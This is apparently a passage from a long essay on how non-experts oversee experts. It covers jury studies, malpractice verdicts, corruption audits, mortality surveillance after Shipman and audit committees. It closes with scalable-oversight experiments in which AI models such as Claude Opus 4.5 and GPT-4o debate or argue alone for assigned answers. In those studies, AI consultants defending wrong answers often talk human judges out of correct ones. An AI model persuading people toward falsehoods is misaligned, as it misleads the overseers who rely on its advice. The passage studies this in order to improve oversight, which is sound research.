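Mock jurors usually decide alone, but Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, put 192 students into 32 juries of six. The case, adapted from Cooper and colleagues, was about a worker who blamed his cancer on PCBs. Each side's expert described a study of rats, one strong and one weak. The strong study, unlike the weak one, had a control group, gave the rats realistic doses and had passed peer review. The researchers switched the strong study between the worker's side and the company's, so that sympathy for one side could not reliably produce the right answer.

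Every jury heard lawyers attack both experts over their credentials, their fees and how often they testified for one side. Half the juries also heard a lawyer expose the flaws in the weak study. The students rated each expert's credibility on a six-point scale before and after they discussed the case.

| What the cross-examination covered | Strong expert, before and after | Weak expert, before and after | Gap after discussion |
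|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials, fees and the flaws | 4.52 → 5.07 | 4.45 → 3.52 | 1.55 |
| Credentials and fees only | 4.64 → 4.76 | 4.88 → 4.36 | 0.40 |

Before discussion, exposing the flaws had done little to help students tell the strong expert from the weak one. After discussion, the students who had heard about the flaws trusted the strong expert more and the weak one less, so they were responding to the experts' quality rather than becoming sceptical of experts in general. Discussion seems to have helped people use a criticism that few had known how to use alone. However, the criticism included a missing control group, the flaw that jurors find easiest to understand.

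The effect of discussion on verdicts is less certain. Salerno and colleagues conclude that discussion made individual verdicts more accurate only when the lawyer had exposed the flaws. That conclusion depends on the statistical model, because average accuracy scores rose by about 1.2 points on a 22-point scale whether or not the lawyer had done so. When the lawyer had not, students who dislike demanding mental work became slightly less accurate, though this result fell just short of significance.

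Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that the stronger science supported. About a fifth ran out of time, and the rest agreed on the wrong verdict. These verdicts are hard to reconcile with the students' individual scores, which averaged about 17 out of 22 after discussion and suggest that most students favoured the right side. The credibility ratings are better evidence than either the verdicts or the scores.

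In the recorded discussions, 80% of the students' comments about the experts concerned the substance of the testimony and 14% concerned matters such as credentials and pay. Juries that spent a larger share of their time on such matters were somewhat more likely to reach the right verdict, although the 95% confidence interval for this effect includes zero.

The researchers think this happened because students who had understood the science became more persuasive when they added a simpler argument, such as that the other expert often testified for companies. The researchers had made these simpler arguments irrelevant to whose study was better, so the arguments could help only by winning over people whom the better argument had not convinced.

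### When a majority is more accurate than one person

A group can also be more accurate than its members without any discussion. Suppose three judges each have a 60% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 64.8%

The gain increases with more judges, but only under the right conditions.

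| Each judge's accuracy | One judge | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, independent mistakes | 60% | 64.8% | 75.3% |
| 60%, identical mistakes | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 40%, independent mistakes | 40% | 35.2% | 24.7% |

If the judges all make the same mistakes, the extra votes add nothing, just as Goldman's disciple adds nothing to a teacher's opinion. If each judge is more often wrong than right, a majority vote is even more likely to be wrong. Jurors hear the same testimony and mostly lack the same training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes about technical evidence.

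But jurors can explain things to one another as well as vote. Suppose only 10% of people would realise why it matters that an experimenter knew the expected result. A jury of 12 drawn at random would have a 72% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9¹²), and a jury of six would have a 47% chance. That juror would still have to recognise the problem during the trial and persuade the others.

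Jurors remember more as a group than individually. *The Role of the Jury in Modern Malpractice Law* (Peters, 2002) describes research in which individual mock jurors had rather weak memories of the trial, but each group's pooled memories covered 90% of the facts and 80% of the judge's instructions. Pooling memories is useful in a long trial, but it would have done little for McAuliff and Duckworth's jurors, whose problem was not memory. Jurors can easily accept a forgotten date when another juror mentions it, but they need more explanation to see why a confound matters.

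### Malpractice verdicts and doctors' ratings

Malpractice trials offer a rare chance to check the verdicts of real juries, because doctors often review the same cases independently. In the best-known study that Peters describes, a New Jersey insurer had doctors review each claim when it arrived and label it "indefensible", "unclear" or "defensible". Researchers later examined 8,231 claims from 1977 to 1992 and compared the labels with the verdicts in the cases that went to trial.

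*Doctors & Juries* (Peters, 2007) brought together three decades of such research. Its main figures, as reported in the ABA Journal's *Med-Mal Rx*, appear below beside the New Jersey results.

| Reviewers' opinion of the evidence of negligence | Patients who won in New Jersey | Patients who won across the research |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (or "indefensible") | 42% | 50% |
| Unclear | 30% | 20% to 30% |
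| Weak (or "defensible") | 21% | 10% to 20% |

If the reviewers were right, juries found against about 50% of negligent doctors and 10% to 20% of those who weren't negligent. A verdict against a doctor should then multiply the odds of negligence by 2.5 to 5, or by only two on the New Jersey figures. A verdict for the doctor is weaker evidence. If the chance of negligence was 50% before the trial, it would still be over a third after the doctor won.

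Smaller studies had similar results. In one, anaesthetists reviewed 12 scenarios based on real trials and disagreed strongly with the jury in five. In four of those five, the jury had cleared a doctor whom the anaesthetists faulted. Another study found that patients won two of four trials in which reviewers had called the care bad, two of 11 in which they had called it ambiguous, and none of 13 in which they had called it good. Those counts total 28 trials, although Peters says 26 cases went to trial.

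The reviewers' ratings can be wrong. The New Jersey doctors had limited information and were judging fellow doctors for the doctors' own insurer. The researchers thought the ratings probably understated negligence, in which case some patients who won "defensible" cases deserved to win. Reviewers also disagree with one another. At one hospital, internal reviews of malpractice claims conflicted or were ambiguous more than 30% of the time.

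Errors like these would make juries look less accurate than they are, but they cannot easily explain the low hit rate. Doctors who are reluctant to criticise colleagues should be fairly reliable when they call a colleague's care indefensible, yet patients lost most of the trials in which doctors had made that judgement.

Some of those patients may have lost for good reasons. A patient has to prove both that the doctor was negligent and that the negligence caused the injury, and a reviewer's rating of the care may not cover causation. Cases that go to trial are also unusual, since insurers have a strong incentive to settle those they expect to lose. An "indefensible" case that reaches a jury may have a weakness in the patient's claim that made it worth defending.

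### Why juries favour doctors

When juries and reviewers disagree, the jury is usually more lenient toward doctors, contrary to the common belief that juries side with injured patients against rich doctors. Peters suggests that jurors take the burden of proof seriously and find for the doctor when they can't choose between opposing experts.

This fits the experiments surprisingly well. If two conflicting experts make jurors doubt expert testimony in general, the side that needs an expert to prove its case will suffer most. In the criminal trial that Levett followed up, jurors doubted an expert for the defence, and convictions rose. A malpractice patient usually needs an expert to show that the doctor fell below the proper standard, so similar doubt would lead to more verdicts for the doctor. General scepticism could therefore lower both the false-alarm rate and the hit rate in malpractice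 trials.

Another explanation, Peters told Live Science in *Juries Overwhelmingly Side With Doctors in Malpractice Cases*, is that the doctors might have better hired experts. Neil Vidmar, a law professor at Duke, pointed out that most jurors know and trust their own doctor. An Ohio study that Peters cites supports Vidmar's explanation. It found that juries treated doctors more favourably than other health workers, even after allowing for the severity of the injury and the type of malpractice. Cases against nurses and other health workers often need experts too, so doubt about experts can't easily explain that difference.

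Many jurors also distrust plaintiffs. In one survey, a third of potential jurors thought that patients who sue for malpractice were looking for easy money. A jury that starts with that suspicion may clear a negligent doctor even if it understands the medicine.

### How both sets of results can be true

Jurors in experiments miss confounds and biased experimenters, while real malpractice verdicts lean toward the doctors' ratings. These results are compatible because the studies test different abilities. An experiment isolates one technical flaw, whereas a malpractice jury also has medical records and witnesses, and often has to settle a dispute about what somebody said or did. Peters notes that many malpractice cases are not technically complicated, such as those in which a patient received the wrong dose.

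An overall hit rate of 50% could be an average of very different rates for different types of case. Suppose that half of all malpractice trials depend on plain facts and half on technical judgement, and that the share of doctors who were negligent is the same in both halves.

| Type of trial (invented figures) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain facts | 80% | 10% |
| Technical judgement | 20% | 20% |
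| All trials together | 50% | 15% |

The juries in this example cannot tell good care from bad in the technical trials, since they find against careful and negligent doctors equally often. Yet their overall results match those in Peters's review.

In a small study of lawsuits over oxytocin, a drug used to start or speed up labour, patients won 14 of the 16 cases in which the jury heard evidence of a contraindication, meaning a reason not to give the drug to that patient. They lost six of the seven cases without such evidence. This suggests that jurors can apply a medical rule they did not know beforehand if an expert states it and they can compare it with the patient's records. Lay members of lawyers' committees can judge missed deadlines in the same way. This is close to the situation that Milgrom and Roberts described, in which one side reveals a verifiable fact and the decision-maker can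 see its importance.

No such rule settles whether a surgeon should have operated a day earlier, or whether a study's questions were different enough to explain its result. On such questions, the opposing experts give the jury two judgements to choose between.

### Watching real juries deliberate

Almost nobody is allowed to watch a real jury deliberate. Shari Seidman Diamond recounts in *Beyond Fantasy and Nightmare* (2006) that researchers at the University of Chicago once made audio recordings of several civil juries. When they played one at a judicial conference, the uproar led to a law against recording federal juries, even for research.

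The main exception is the Arizona project that produced the jurors' questions described by Hans. Arizona's courts let Diamond and colleagues film 50 civil trials and the deliberations that followed because the state wanted to know the effects of several jury reforms it had introduced. According to the American Bar Foundation's *Researching Law* (2007), jurors knew about the cameras and 95% agreed to take part. The cameras may have made some of them more conscientious, but they were deciding real cases with consequences for the people involved.

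The Arizona jurors' questions suggest that they tried hard to understand the evidence. An American Bar Association study of four very complex trials, which Peters summarises, found something similar. Understanding varied widely between jurors, but the most capable led the discussion and explained the evidence to the rest. The jurors noticed when experts disagreed and rejected those who seemed most like hired guns. They gave the most weight to experts who were easy to understand and those who had a personal relationship with one of the parties, such as the patient's own doctor.

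These habits are sensible but don't guarantee accuracy. A patient's own doctor knows the patient but may know little about what caused a rare disease, and a clear explanation can be wrong. Recordings of a deliberation also don't show whether the verdict was correct. Researchers could better assess the jurors' accuracy by having independent specialists review the expert evidence from the filmed trials, then comparing the specialists' opinions with what the jurors said about it.

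### Neutral experts and experts who testify together

Because the parties choose their own experts, jurors can get a false impression of how divided a field is. Suppose 90 of 100 specialists think a chemical could not have caused a worker's illness and 10 think it could. Each side calls one specialist who agrees with it, so the jury hears one expert on each side. A judge who picked a specialist at random would get the majority view 90% of the time. If the judge picked three at random, most of them would hold that view about 97% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1).

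American federal judges can appoint their own experts, and they have used panels of scientists in litigation over breast implants. A neutral expert spares jurors from choosing between two hired ones, but the verdict then depends heavily on that expert being right. Roy Meadow's reputation did harm in the Clark case even though the court had not appointed him.

Random selection also wouldn't help if most of the field were wrong, because the neutral expert would probably share the mistake. In practice, judges choose the expert, and Hans and Saks (2018) warn in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* that judges may not be good at telling sound testimony from unsound. A judge could reduce the risk by asking a scientific society to nominate candidates and letting both sides question whoever is appointed.

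Courts could also keep the parties' experts but change how they testify. Diamond asks why jurors should have to compare two completely different presentations, often with days of other testimony between them. Northwestern Law's *Professor Shari Diamond Examines the Interplay of Science and the Law* describes two remedies. The opposing experts could testify back to back or write a joint report listing where they agree and disagree.

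A joint report could help jurors weigh the evidence as well as reveal hidden facts. If both experts agreed in writing that a study's missing control group made its result nearly worthless, jurors would not have to work that out or decide which expert to believe. But the points still in dispute would probably be the hardest, and jurors would be no better equipped to settle them. Experts might also agree on a point because they share a professional blind spot.

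There is little evidence yet on whether such methods improve verdicts. In *Expert Evidence*, Kovera describes three studies of concurrent testimony, in which the opposing experts give evidence together. The studies examine whether it makes psychologists less likely to favour the side that hired them, whether it improves jurors' decisions, and whether it changes which experts lawyers hire. Kovera had collected the data but was still analysing them. The effect on hiring could matter as much as the effect on jurors, because lawyers who expect their expert to face a well-informed rival have more reason to choose one whose work will withstand criticism.

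## Audits and outcome statistics

Jurors who hear two experts have to judge the experts' reasoning. Some overseers can instead check the result of the work, such as how much rock a road contains or how many of a doctor's patients died. Someone with the right skills still has to measure the result and determine what would be normal, but the overseer then only has to compare the two numbers.

### Digging up village roads

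In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested audits in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rock and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800 in public money. An elected local team bought the materials, hired the workers and had to account for everything it spent, so any stolen money had to appear in the accounts as spending on something else.

Once the roads were finished, engineers dug ten holes at random points along each one and measured the layers. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken compared the estimated cost of each road with the cost the village had reported. Some material always blows off lorries or stays in the hole, so Olken built four short test roads, measuring every load beforehand, to find out how much disappears without any theft.

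Suppose a road is 1,000 metres long and 3 metres wide, and the holes show a layer of rock 10 centimetres deep. The road contains 300 cubic metres of rock. If the test roads lost 10% of their rock, the builders must have used about 333 cubic metres (300 ÷ 0.9). If the village reported buying 420 cubic metres, then about 87 cubic metres, or 21% of the reported amount, is unaccounted for.

These villages normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before building began, Olken told a randomly chosen group of villages that an audit was certain and that the auditors would read out their findings at a village meeting. In a separate random draw, he chose villages where researchers would hand out hundreds of invitations to the meetings at which the local team explained its spending. About half of these villages also received anonymous comment forms. Because the two draws were independent,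 some villages had both an audit and invitations. The table shows how much of the reported road spending was missing.

| What changed | Spending examined | Missing without the change | Missing with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain audit | Whole road | 27.7% | 19.2% |
| Invitations | Whole road | 25.2% | 23.0% |
| Invitations | Wages | 36.9% | 18.0% |
| Invitations | Materials | 20.9% | 22.1% |

The effect of audits on the whole road is not quite significant at the 5% level (p = 0.058), but it is significant when Olken includes smaller works such as culverts and retaining walls (p = 0.034). Villages that auditors visited during construction did no better than those expecting an audit only afterwards, so the threat of an audit probably mattered more than anything the auditors corrected.

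Almost a fifth of the money was still missing even when an audit was certain. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly procedural, such as badly kept ledgers or missing receipts. Villages with worse paperwork did have more money missing, while the auditors' scores for the physical road did not predict the loss. Poor paperwork was therefore a useful clue, although a missing receipt rarely proves theft.

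Villages reported prices almost exactly right. Nearly all the missing money came from exaggerated quantities, which are the part of the accounts that outsiders find hardest to check. Anyone can ask a supplier the price of gravel, but finding out how much gravel is in a road takes a survey.

Audits may also have encouraged a different abuse. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages. Only 30% of all households had such work. The auditors did not check who got the jobs. Olken found some evidence that the relatives were getting favours, rather than being hired because officials trusted them to work hard.

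### Why villagers protected wages but not gravel

The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, and the missing share of wages fell by half. The missing share of materials did not fall, and materials made up most of the cost, so the effect on missing spending for the whole road was small and not statistically significant.

Olken's preferred explanation is that villagers had more to gain from protecting wages. Local teams often persuaded people to work unpaid for the good of the village and then charged the project for their labour. A worker who exposed this might get the money personally, whereas someone who exposed missing gravel would get a slightly better road, shared with the whole village, and might make an enemy of the village head. Economists call the gravel case a free-rider problem, because everyone would rather somebody else reported it.

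The other possibility is that villagers could tell when wages were missing but not when gravel was. Olken considers this less likely, partly because villagers' suspicions of corruption tended to match inflated prices for materials but not missing wages. But their suspicions did not match missing quantities of materials either, and that was where nearly all the theft was. Olken found that the invitations reduced missing wages less in villages where more of the workers came from elsewhere and could not attend the meetings. This fits both explanations equally well, since workers know best what they were paid. Both are probably partly right.

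Villagers may also do less when they expect an auditor to check the spending. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020), a reanalysis of the same experiment, found that the invitations and comment forms considerably reduced missing spending in villages without an audit but had no effect in villages with one. The benefits of two kinds of oversight therefore do not simply add up. Because nearly half of Olken's villages had an audit, his averages may also understate what villagers can achieve alone.

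### Community monitoring of clinics in Uganda

A well-known trial in Uganda suggested that ordinary citizens could improve medical care. Björkman and Svensson (2009), in *Power to the People*, told villagers and clinic staff how well their local clinic was performing and brought them together to agree on improvements. Deaths among children under five fell by 33%, and waiting times and staff absences also fell. Funders spent hundreds of millions of dollars on programmes inspired by the trial, even though only 25 clinics had received the intervention.

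Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, repeated the approach on a larger scale. Across 187 clinics, they compared those that received the full programme with those that received none, and they followed 7,288 households. Villagers saw a report card comparing their clinic with the district average, drew up a plan, and then met the staff to agree on a joint plan.

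Twenty months later, care and patient satisfaction had improved slightly, each by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Child deaths, other health outcomes and visits to the clinics had not measurably changed. Citizens were monitoring the staff no more than before, so the small improvements in care probably came from the programme's direct effect on health workers, who may have felt watched or learned that their clinic was below average.

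*The Weakness of Bottom-Up Accountability* (2019), an earlier version of the study, reports that treated clinics were about six percentage points less likely to run out of important drugs. Care also appeared to improve more where local officials had attended the meetings, which suggests, as Olken's audits do, that people respond more to scrutiny from above. But only 20% of the surveyed households in treated areas had heard of the report cards or the meetings. The trial is therefore strong evidence about the effects of such a programme, but weaker evidence about what well-informed citizens could achieve.

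Raffler and colleagues think the two trials had different results mainly because Ugandan children had become healthier. At the time of the first trial, 117 of every 1,000 children died before the age of five, compared with 59 when the second began. In the larger trial, the programme did reduce deaths in the areas with the highest child mortality. That supports their explanation, although results for subgroups are less reliable than results for a whole trial. Chance may also have exaggerated the effect in the first trial, which had few clinics.

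### Turning a run of deaths into an alarm

Patient deaths are harder to interpret than missing gravel, because good doctors' patients die too. The overseer needs to know how many deaths to expect, and how many more would be too many to attribute to chance.

The case of Harold Shipman, the English family doctor whose murders led to the reform of the General Medical Council, shows that death statistics can reveal the scale of a doctor's crimes. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes how Professor Richard Baker compared the number of death certificates Shipman signed with the number expected based on other local doctors. By 1998 Shipman had signed about 224 more than expected for patients aged 65 or over who died at home or in his practice. A public inquiry later examined the deaths individually and confirmed almost exactly that number of victims in this age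 group. Baker had made his estimate without deciding whether Shipman had killed any particular patient.

Baker was looking back after Shipman's arrest. A regulator watching the figures as they arrive needs a rule for when to act. One such rule is the sequential probability ratio test, which has its origins in wartime quality control. It asks how much better one explanation fits the deaths than another. Suppose a doctor should have *E* deaths a year, and the regulator wants to know if the true rate is *R* times as high. If deaths occur independently and at random, then after a year with *O* observed deaths, the ratio of the two probabilities is

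P(*O* deaths if the rate is *R* × *E*) ÷ P(*O* deaths if the rate is *E*) = *R*^*O* × e^(−(*R* − 1)*E*)

Taking the natural logarithm turns this into a score that the regulator can add up from year to year:

yearly score = *O* ln *R* − (*R* − 1)*E*

Each death raises the total by ln *R*, and the expected deaths lower it. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold. *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test* gives the threshold for the ratio as (1 − β) ÷ α, where α is the accepted risk of a false alarm and β is the accepted risk of missing a real problem. If both risks are 1%, the ratio must reach 99, so the total must reach ln 99, or about 4.6.

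Suppose a doctor is expected to have 10 deaths a year but has 16, and the regulator is testing for a doubled rate. The yearly score is 16 × 0.693 − 10 = 1.09. The total is 4.36 after four years and 5.45 after five, so the alarm sounds in the fifth year. The table shows the results for other numbers of deaths, assuming the same number every year.

| Deaths a year, with 10 expected | Yearly score | When the alarm sounds |
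|---|---|---|
| 10 | −3.07 | Never |
| 14 | −0.30 | Never |
| 16 | 1.09 | Fifth year |
| 20 | 3.86 | Second year |
| 30 | 10.79 | First year |

Fourteen deaths a year would never set off this alarm, even though that is four more than expected, because 14 is closer to the 10 expected at a normal rate than to the 20 expected at a doubled rate. A regulator worried about smaller excesses could test for a smaller *R*.

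A long good record can also hide a recent change. After five years with exactly 10 deaths each, the total would be about −15. If the doctor then began killing 10 patients a year, the alarm would not sound until the sixth year of the murders. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, describes a version of the test that never lets the total fall below zero. That version would sound the alarm in the second year of the murders. But a blameless doctor will eventually have a run of bad luck long enough to set it off, so the 1% false-alarm rate no longer holds indefinitely.

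### What the test would have caught

In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (2003), Spiegelhalter and colleagues applied the sequential test to past scandals. They found that it could have identified Shipman in 1985, when most of his victims were still alive, 13 years before his arrest. But with a different data source and comparison group, it would not have identified him until 1997. A regulator at the time would not have known which comparison to trust.

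They also examined heart surgery on babies at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, where the sequential test could have raised an alarm once national figures for 1991 were available for comparison. *Shewhart's Forgotten Lessons* (2001) had already used Bristol and Shipman to argue that medicine should learn from how manufacturers detect unusual variation. A public inquiry estimated that 30 to 35 more babies died at Bristol between 1991 and 1995 than would have died at a typical unit. Someone who didn't know how to operate on a baby's heart could have seen that something was wrong, but not whether the surgeons, the equipment or the care after surgery was to blame.

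These tests used cases that the researchers already knew were bad. The Bristol comparison at least used figures that existed at the time, whereas nobody was collecting death rates for individual family doctors when Shipman was at work.

According to *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, researchers at Imperial College have sent monthly alerts about deaths in English hospitals since 2007, and these alerts were critical in detecting problems at Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust that became the subject of a public inquiry. This is better evidence than a retrospective test because the alerts helped expose a problem while it was unfolding.

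### Allowing for how ill the patients were

Even a highly skilled surgeon will have more deaths if they take the most difficult cases. Risk adjustment accounts for this by using facts such as age and other illnesses to estimate each patient's chance of dying, then adding up those chances to get the expected number of deaths. *Debate* gives a formula for scoring each patient separately. The table applies it to a test for doubled odds of death.

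| Patient's expected risk of death | Score if the patient dies | Score if the patient survives |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | +0.67 | −0.02 |
| 40% | +0.36 | −0.34 |

The death of a low-risk patient counts almost twice as much against the surgeon as the death of a high-risk one, and saving a high-risk patient earns much more credit than saving a low-risk one. When all the patients are low-risk, these scores add up to roughly the result of the yearly formula above.

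The adjustment can account only for what the records contain. When the Imperial team studied death rates among family doctors' patients, the rates varied more than 30-fold even after adjustment for age. Because the data contained little about how ill the patients were, the team widened the range that counted as normal. This protects doctors with unusually frail patients but makes a dangerous doctor harder to notice.

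*Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* compared the sequential test with Massachusetts' official reports on deaths after heart bypass surgery, using 83 sets of results, each from one hospital for one year. The test raised six alerts at three hospitals, while the state's reports identified five cases at two. The similar results suggest that an automated test can reproduce much of what a slower official review finds. But both methods relied on death rates and could have shared the same errors about how ill the patients were, so the similarity doesn't show that either found bad surgery.

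### Small numbers and thousands of doctors

A year of data reveals much more about a family doctor with 10 expected deaths a year than about a surgeon with one. If the surgeon's true death rate is double what it should be, two patients will die in an average year, and the score will rise by 2 × 0.693 − 1 = 0.39. At that rate, it would take 12 years to reach the threshold of 4.6, by which time 12 extra patients would have died. A regulator could lower the threshold, but would then accuse more good surgeons.

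Combining doctors' figures can delay detection. Suppose six doctors share a practice with 60 expected deaths a year, and one of them murders 10 patients annually. The practice has 70 deaths a year, only 17% more than expected. Even a test designed to detect an excess of that size would add just 0.79 a year to its running score and raise the alarm in the sixth year, after about 60 murders. If the regulator counted the murderer's patients separately, the test would raise the alarm in the second year, after about 20. Spiegelhalter and Best noted in 2004 that proposals to register patients with practices rather than individual doctors would make monitoring harder.

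False alarms multiply when a regulator monitors everyone. England and Wales had at least 27,000 family doctors, so a 1% false-alarm rate would put about 270 innocent doctors under suspicion. If one of the doctors were a murderer and the test caught them, only about one alarm in 271 would be correct. Monitoring hospitals creates the same problem. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* describes charts for 122 types of diagnosis and procedure at about 135 hospital trusts, or more than 16,000 combinations. If one in a thousand gave a false alarm each month, investigators would have about 16 to look into.

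The Imperial team accounted for the number of doctors when choosing its thresholds. Spiegelhalter and Best report that 12 of 1,009 doctors, including Shipman, crossed one such threshold between 1993 and 1999. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their high rates. *Following Shipman*, the team's published study, reports 33 alarms among the same number of doctors. At that rate, monitoring all 27,000 doctors would have produced nearly 900 alarms.

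*Following Shipman* gives the system a 97% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate for high death rates, not for murder. If a doctor has a high death rate because they care for many dying patients, the alarm is statistically correct even though the doctor has done nothing wrong. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend using the charts only to decide where to look more closely, which is also the best use for complaint counts. An investigator who first checked for data errors and care-home patients could clear many doctors without accusing anyone.

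### How professionals can distort the figures

A doctor can lie about why a patient died but would find it very hard to hide the death. The expected number of deaths is easier to manipulate because it depends on what doctors write about their patients. In the earlier example, the alarm sounded after five years with 16 deaths a year when 10 were expected. If the doctor exaggerated patients' illnesses enough to raise the expected number to 12 a year, the yearly score would fall from 1.09 to −0.91 and the alarm would never sound.

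Surgeons can also improve their figures by refusing patients who are at higher risk than their records show. Suppose the records give a patient a 20% risk of dying, but the surgeon can see that the real risk is 50%. Operating is likely to make the surgeon's figures worse, even if surgery is the patient's best chance. If the surgeon refuses and the patient later dies, the death does not count against the surgeon. A regulator could discourage such refusals by tracking the patients whom surgeons turn away, and could discourage exaggeration by having outsiders check a random sample of records.

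Professionals who know what an audit covers can also shift their misconduct to whatever it leaves out, as Olken's village officials may have done by hiring relatives. A surgeon judged only on deaths within 30 days has less reason to worry about patients who survive with avoidable disabilities. Measuring more outcomes would reduce this problem, but each new measure adds more chances of a false alarm.

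### Expertise on company audit committees

Company accounts are numbers too, but it takes training to know when they are misleading. A company's board usually delegates oversight of the accounts and the outside auditors to an audit committee. Reformers have generally wanted the committee's members to be independent of the managers, for the same reason they want public members on medical boards.

*Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals* (Agrawal and Chadha, 2005) examined 159 American companies that restated their earnings in 2000 or 2001, meaning they corrected profits already published. It compared them with 159 others of similar size in the same industries. The independence of the board and the audit committee had no detectable relationship with restatements. But companies were less likely to restate if the board or the audit committee had an independent director with financial expertise.

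Independence may still matter, since the directors who seemed to make a difference were both independent and financially trained. An independent director without financial training may be willing to challenge the managers but unable to tell which figures to question.

The study can't prove that the experts prevented bad accounting, because well-run companies may find it easier to recruit them. Restatements are an imperfect measure, since they include only errors that somebody found and corrected. Expert directors would probably find more errors and so cause more restatements, which means the study may underestimate how many errors they prevent. On the other hand, a company that successfully hid its false accounts would have counted as a company with accurate accounts.

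## Experiments with human judges and AI debaters

People who check an AI system's answers may know less than the system does, which puts them in the same position as a company director without financial training. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI company using these methods in production, so the evidence comes from experiments.

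In a typical experiment, non-experts answer questions on a subject they know little about, a stronger AI model argues for one answer or another, and the researchers count how many people choose the right one. The researchers know the right answers in advance, which boards and courts usually don't.

### How debate and consultancy work

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge decides which is right. The proposal depends on the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a debater who wants to win should tell the truth, and the judge only has to recognise flaws that the other side points out.

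Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested the idea with questions about little-known developments in science and technology. One of their debates went like this:

1. The judge chose between two statements about American policy in the 1970s and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The true statement was that the government banned supersonic passenger flights, which restricted an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research and then dropped the idea as unviable.
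2. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, each received one statement to defend.
3. Both wrote up to 100 words at the same time, read what the other had written, and replied. They did this for three rounds.
4. The judge read the debate, chose again and gave a new confidence rating.

The debater with the true statement pointed out that Concorde had entered commercial service in 1976. Its opponent replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist.

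Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI model argues for one answer without an opponent and the judge asks it questions. They assign the answer, which is wrong half the time.

According to Carro and colleagues, short debates in 2022 did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Later studies gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), for example, had AI models argue over questions about science-fiction stories, and human judges did better than AI judges. Debate beat consultancy in this kind of test, but some of the benefit may have come from debaters quoting passages that the judge needed. When Kenton, Siegel and colleagues removed the hidden text in 2024, judges who saw a debate no longer consistently did better than judges who answered without help.

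### Debate against a single advocate

Carro and colleagues, who also did not hide a text, analysed answers from 507 people recruited online and divided among five versions of the experiment. About half began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

In the main debate group of 92 people, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In the consultancy group of 80, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain. The published percentages imply the following changes of mind.

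| | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Single advocate | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

The single advocate changed more minds than debate did, but it moved judges away from the truth as often as towards it, while debate moved them mainly towards it. The single advocate also raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 without making them more accurate.

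The result is less fragile than its p-value of 0.028 suggests, because Carro and colleagues had already adjusted that value for the many comparisons in their study. An unadjusted test on the 23 people who changed their minds gives about 0.003. The small groups are a bigger concern. The debate group happened to start ten points below the consultancy group and did worse than random guessing. After the sessions it was nine points ahead, a gap that chance could easily produce with so few people.

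Two further groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group of 127 people and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other group of 105. Across all three groups, it rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This ten-point improvement is probably a better estimate than the 16 points in the main result, and with 324 people it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Even so, the judges were wrong about four times in ten. In the main debate group, people who started with the false general belief improved from 20% correct to 44%, so most still gave the wrong answer after reading a debate in which one side defended the right one. The questions were also simpler than much of the work an overseer would have to check, and no outside specialist had verified the statements.

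### Judges with strong beliefs

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied debate about COVID-19, a subject on which many people had already made up their minds. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific claims were true, such as one comparing cloth masks with surgical ones. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They could cite sources, and the judges could question them.

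| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Both groups improved by about seven points after a debate. Debate's advantage over consultancy was large for mainstream judges, but for sceptics it was under five points and not statistically significant. The 896 sessions came from only 68 judges, so the effective sample size is smaller than 896.

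Consultancy did badly because consultants who argued for the wrong answer were persuasive. In 140 sessions, the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. The judge switched to the wrong answer in just over half of those sessions.

### An adviser who is usually right

Real AI systems are right more than half the time, so they are harder to improve on than an adviser who is wrong half the time, and people who use them know they are usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, therefore told 192 people that their AI adviser was correct most of the time, but not always. Each person answered four questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The AI's own answer was right for three of the four.

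The participants scored 55% before talking to the AI and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by always accepting its answers, so rejecting some of them lowered their score slightly.

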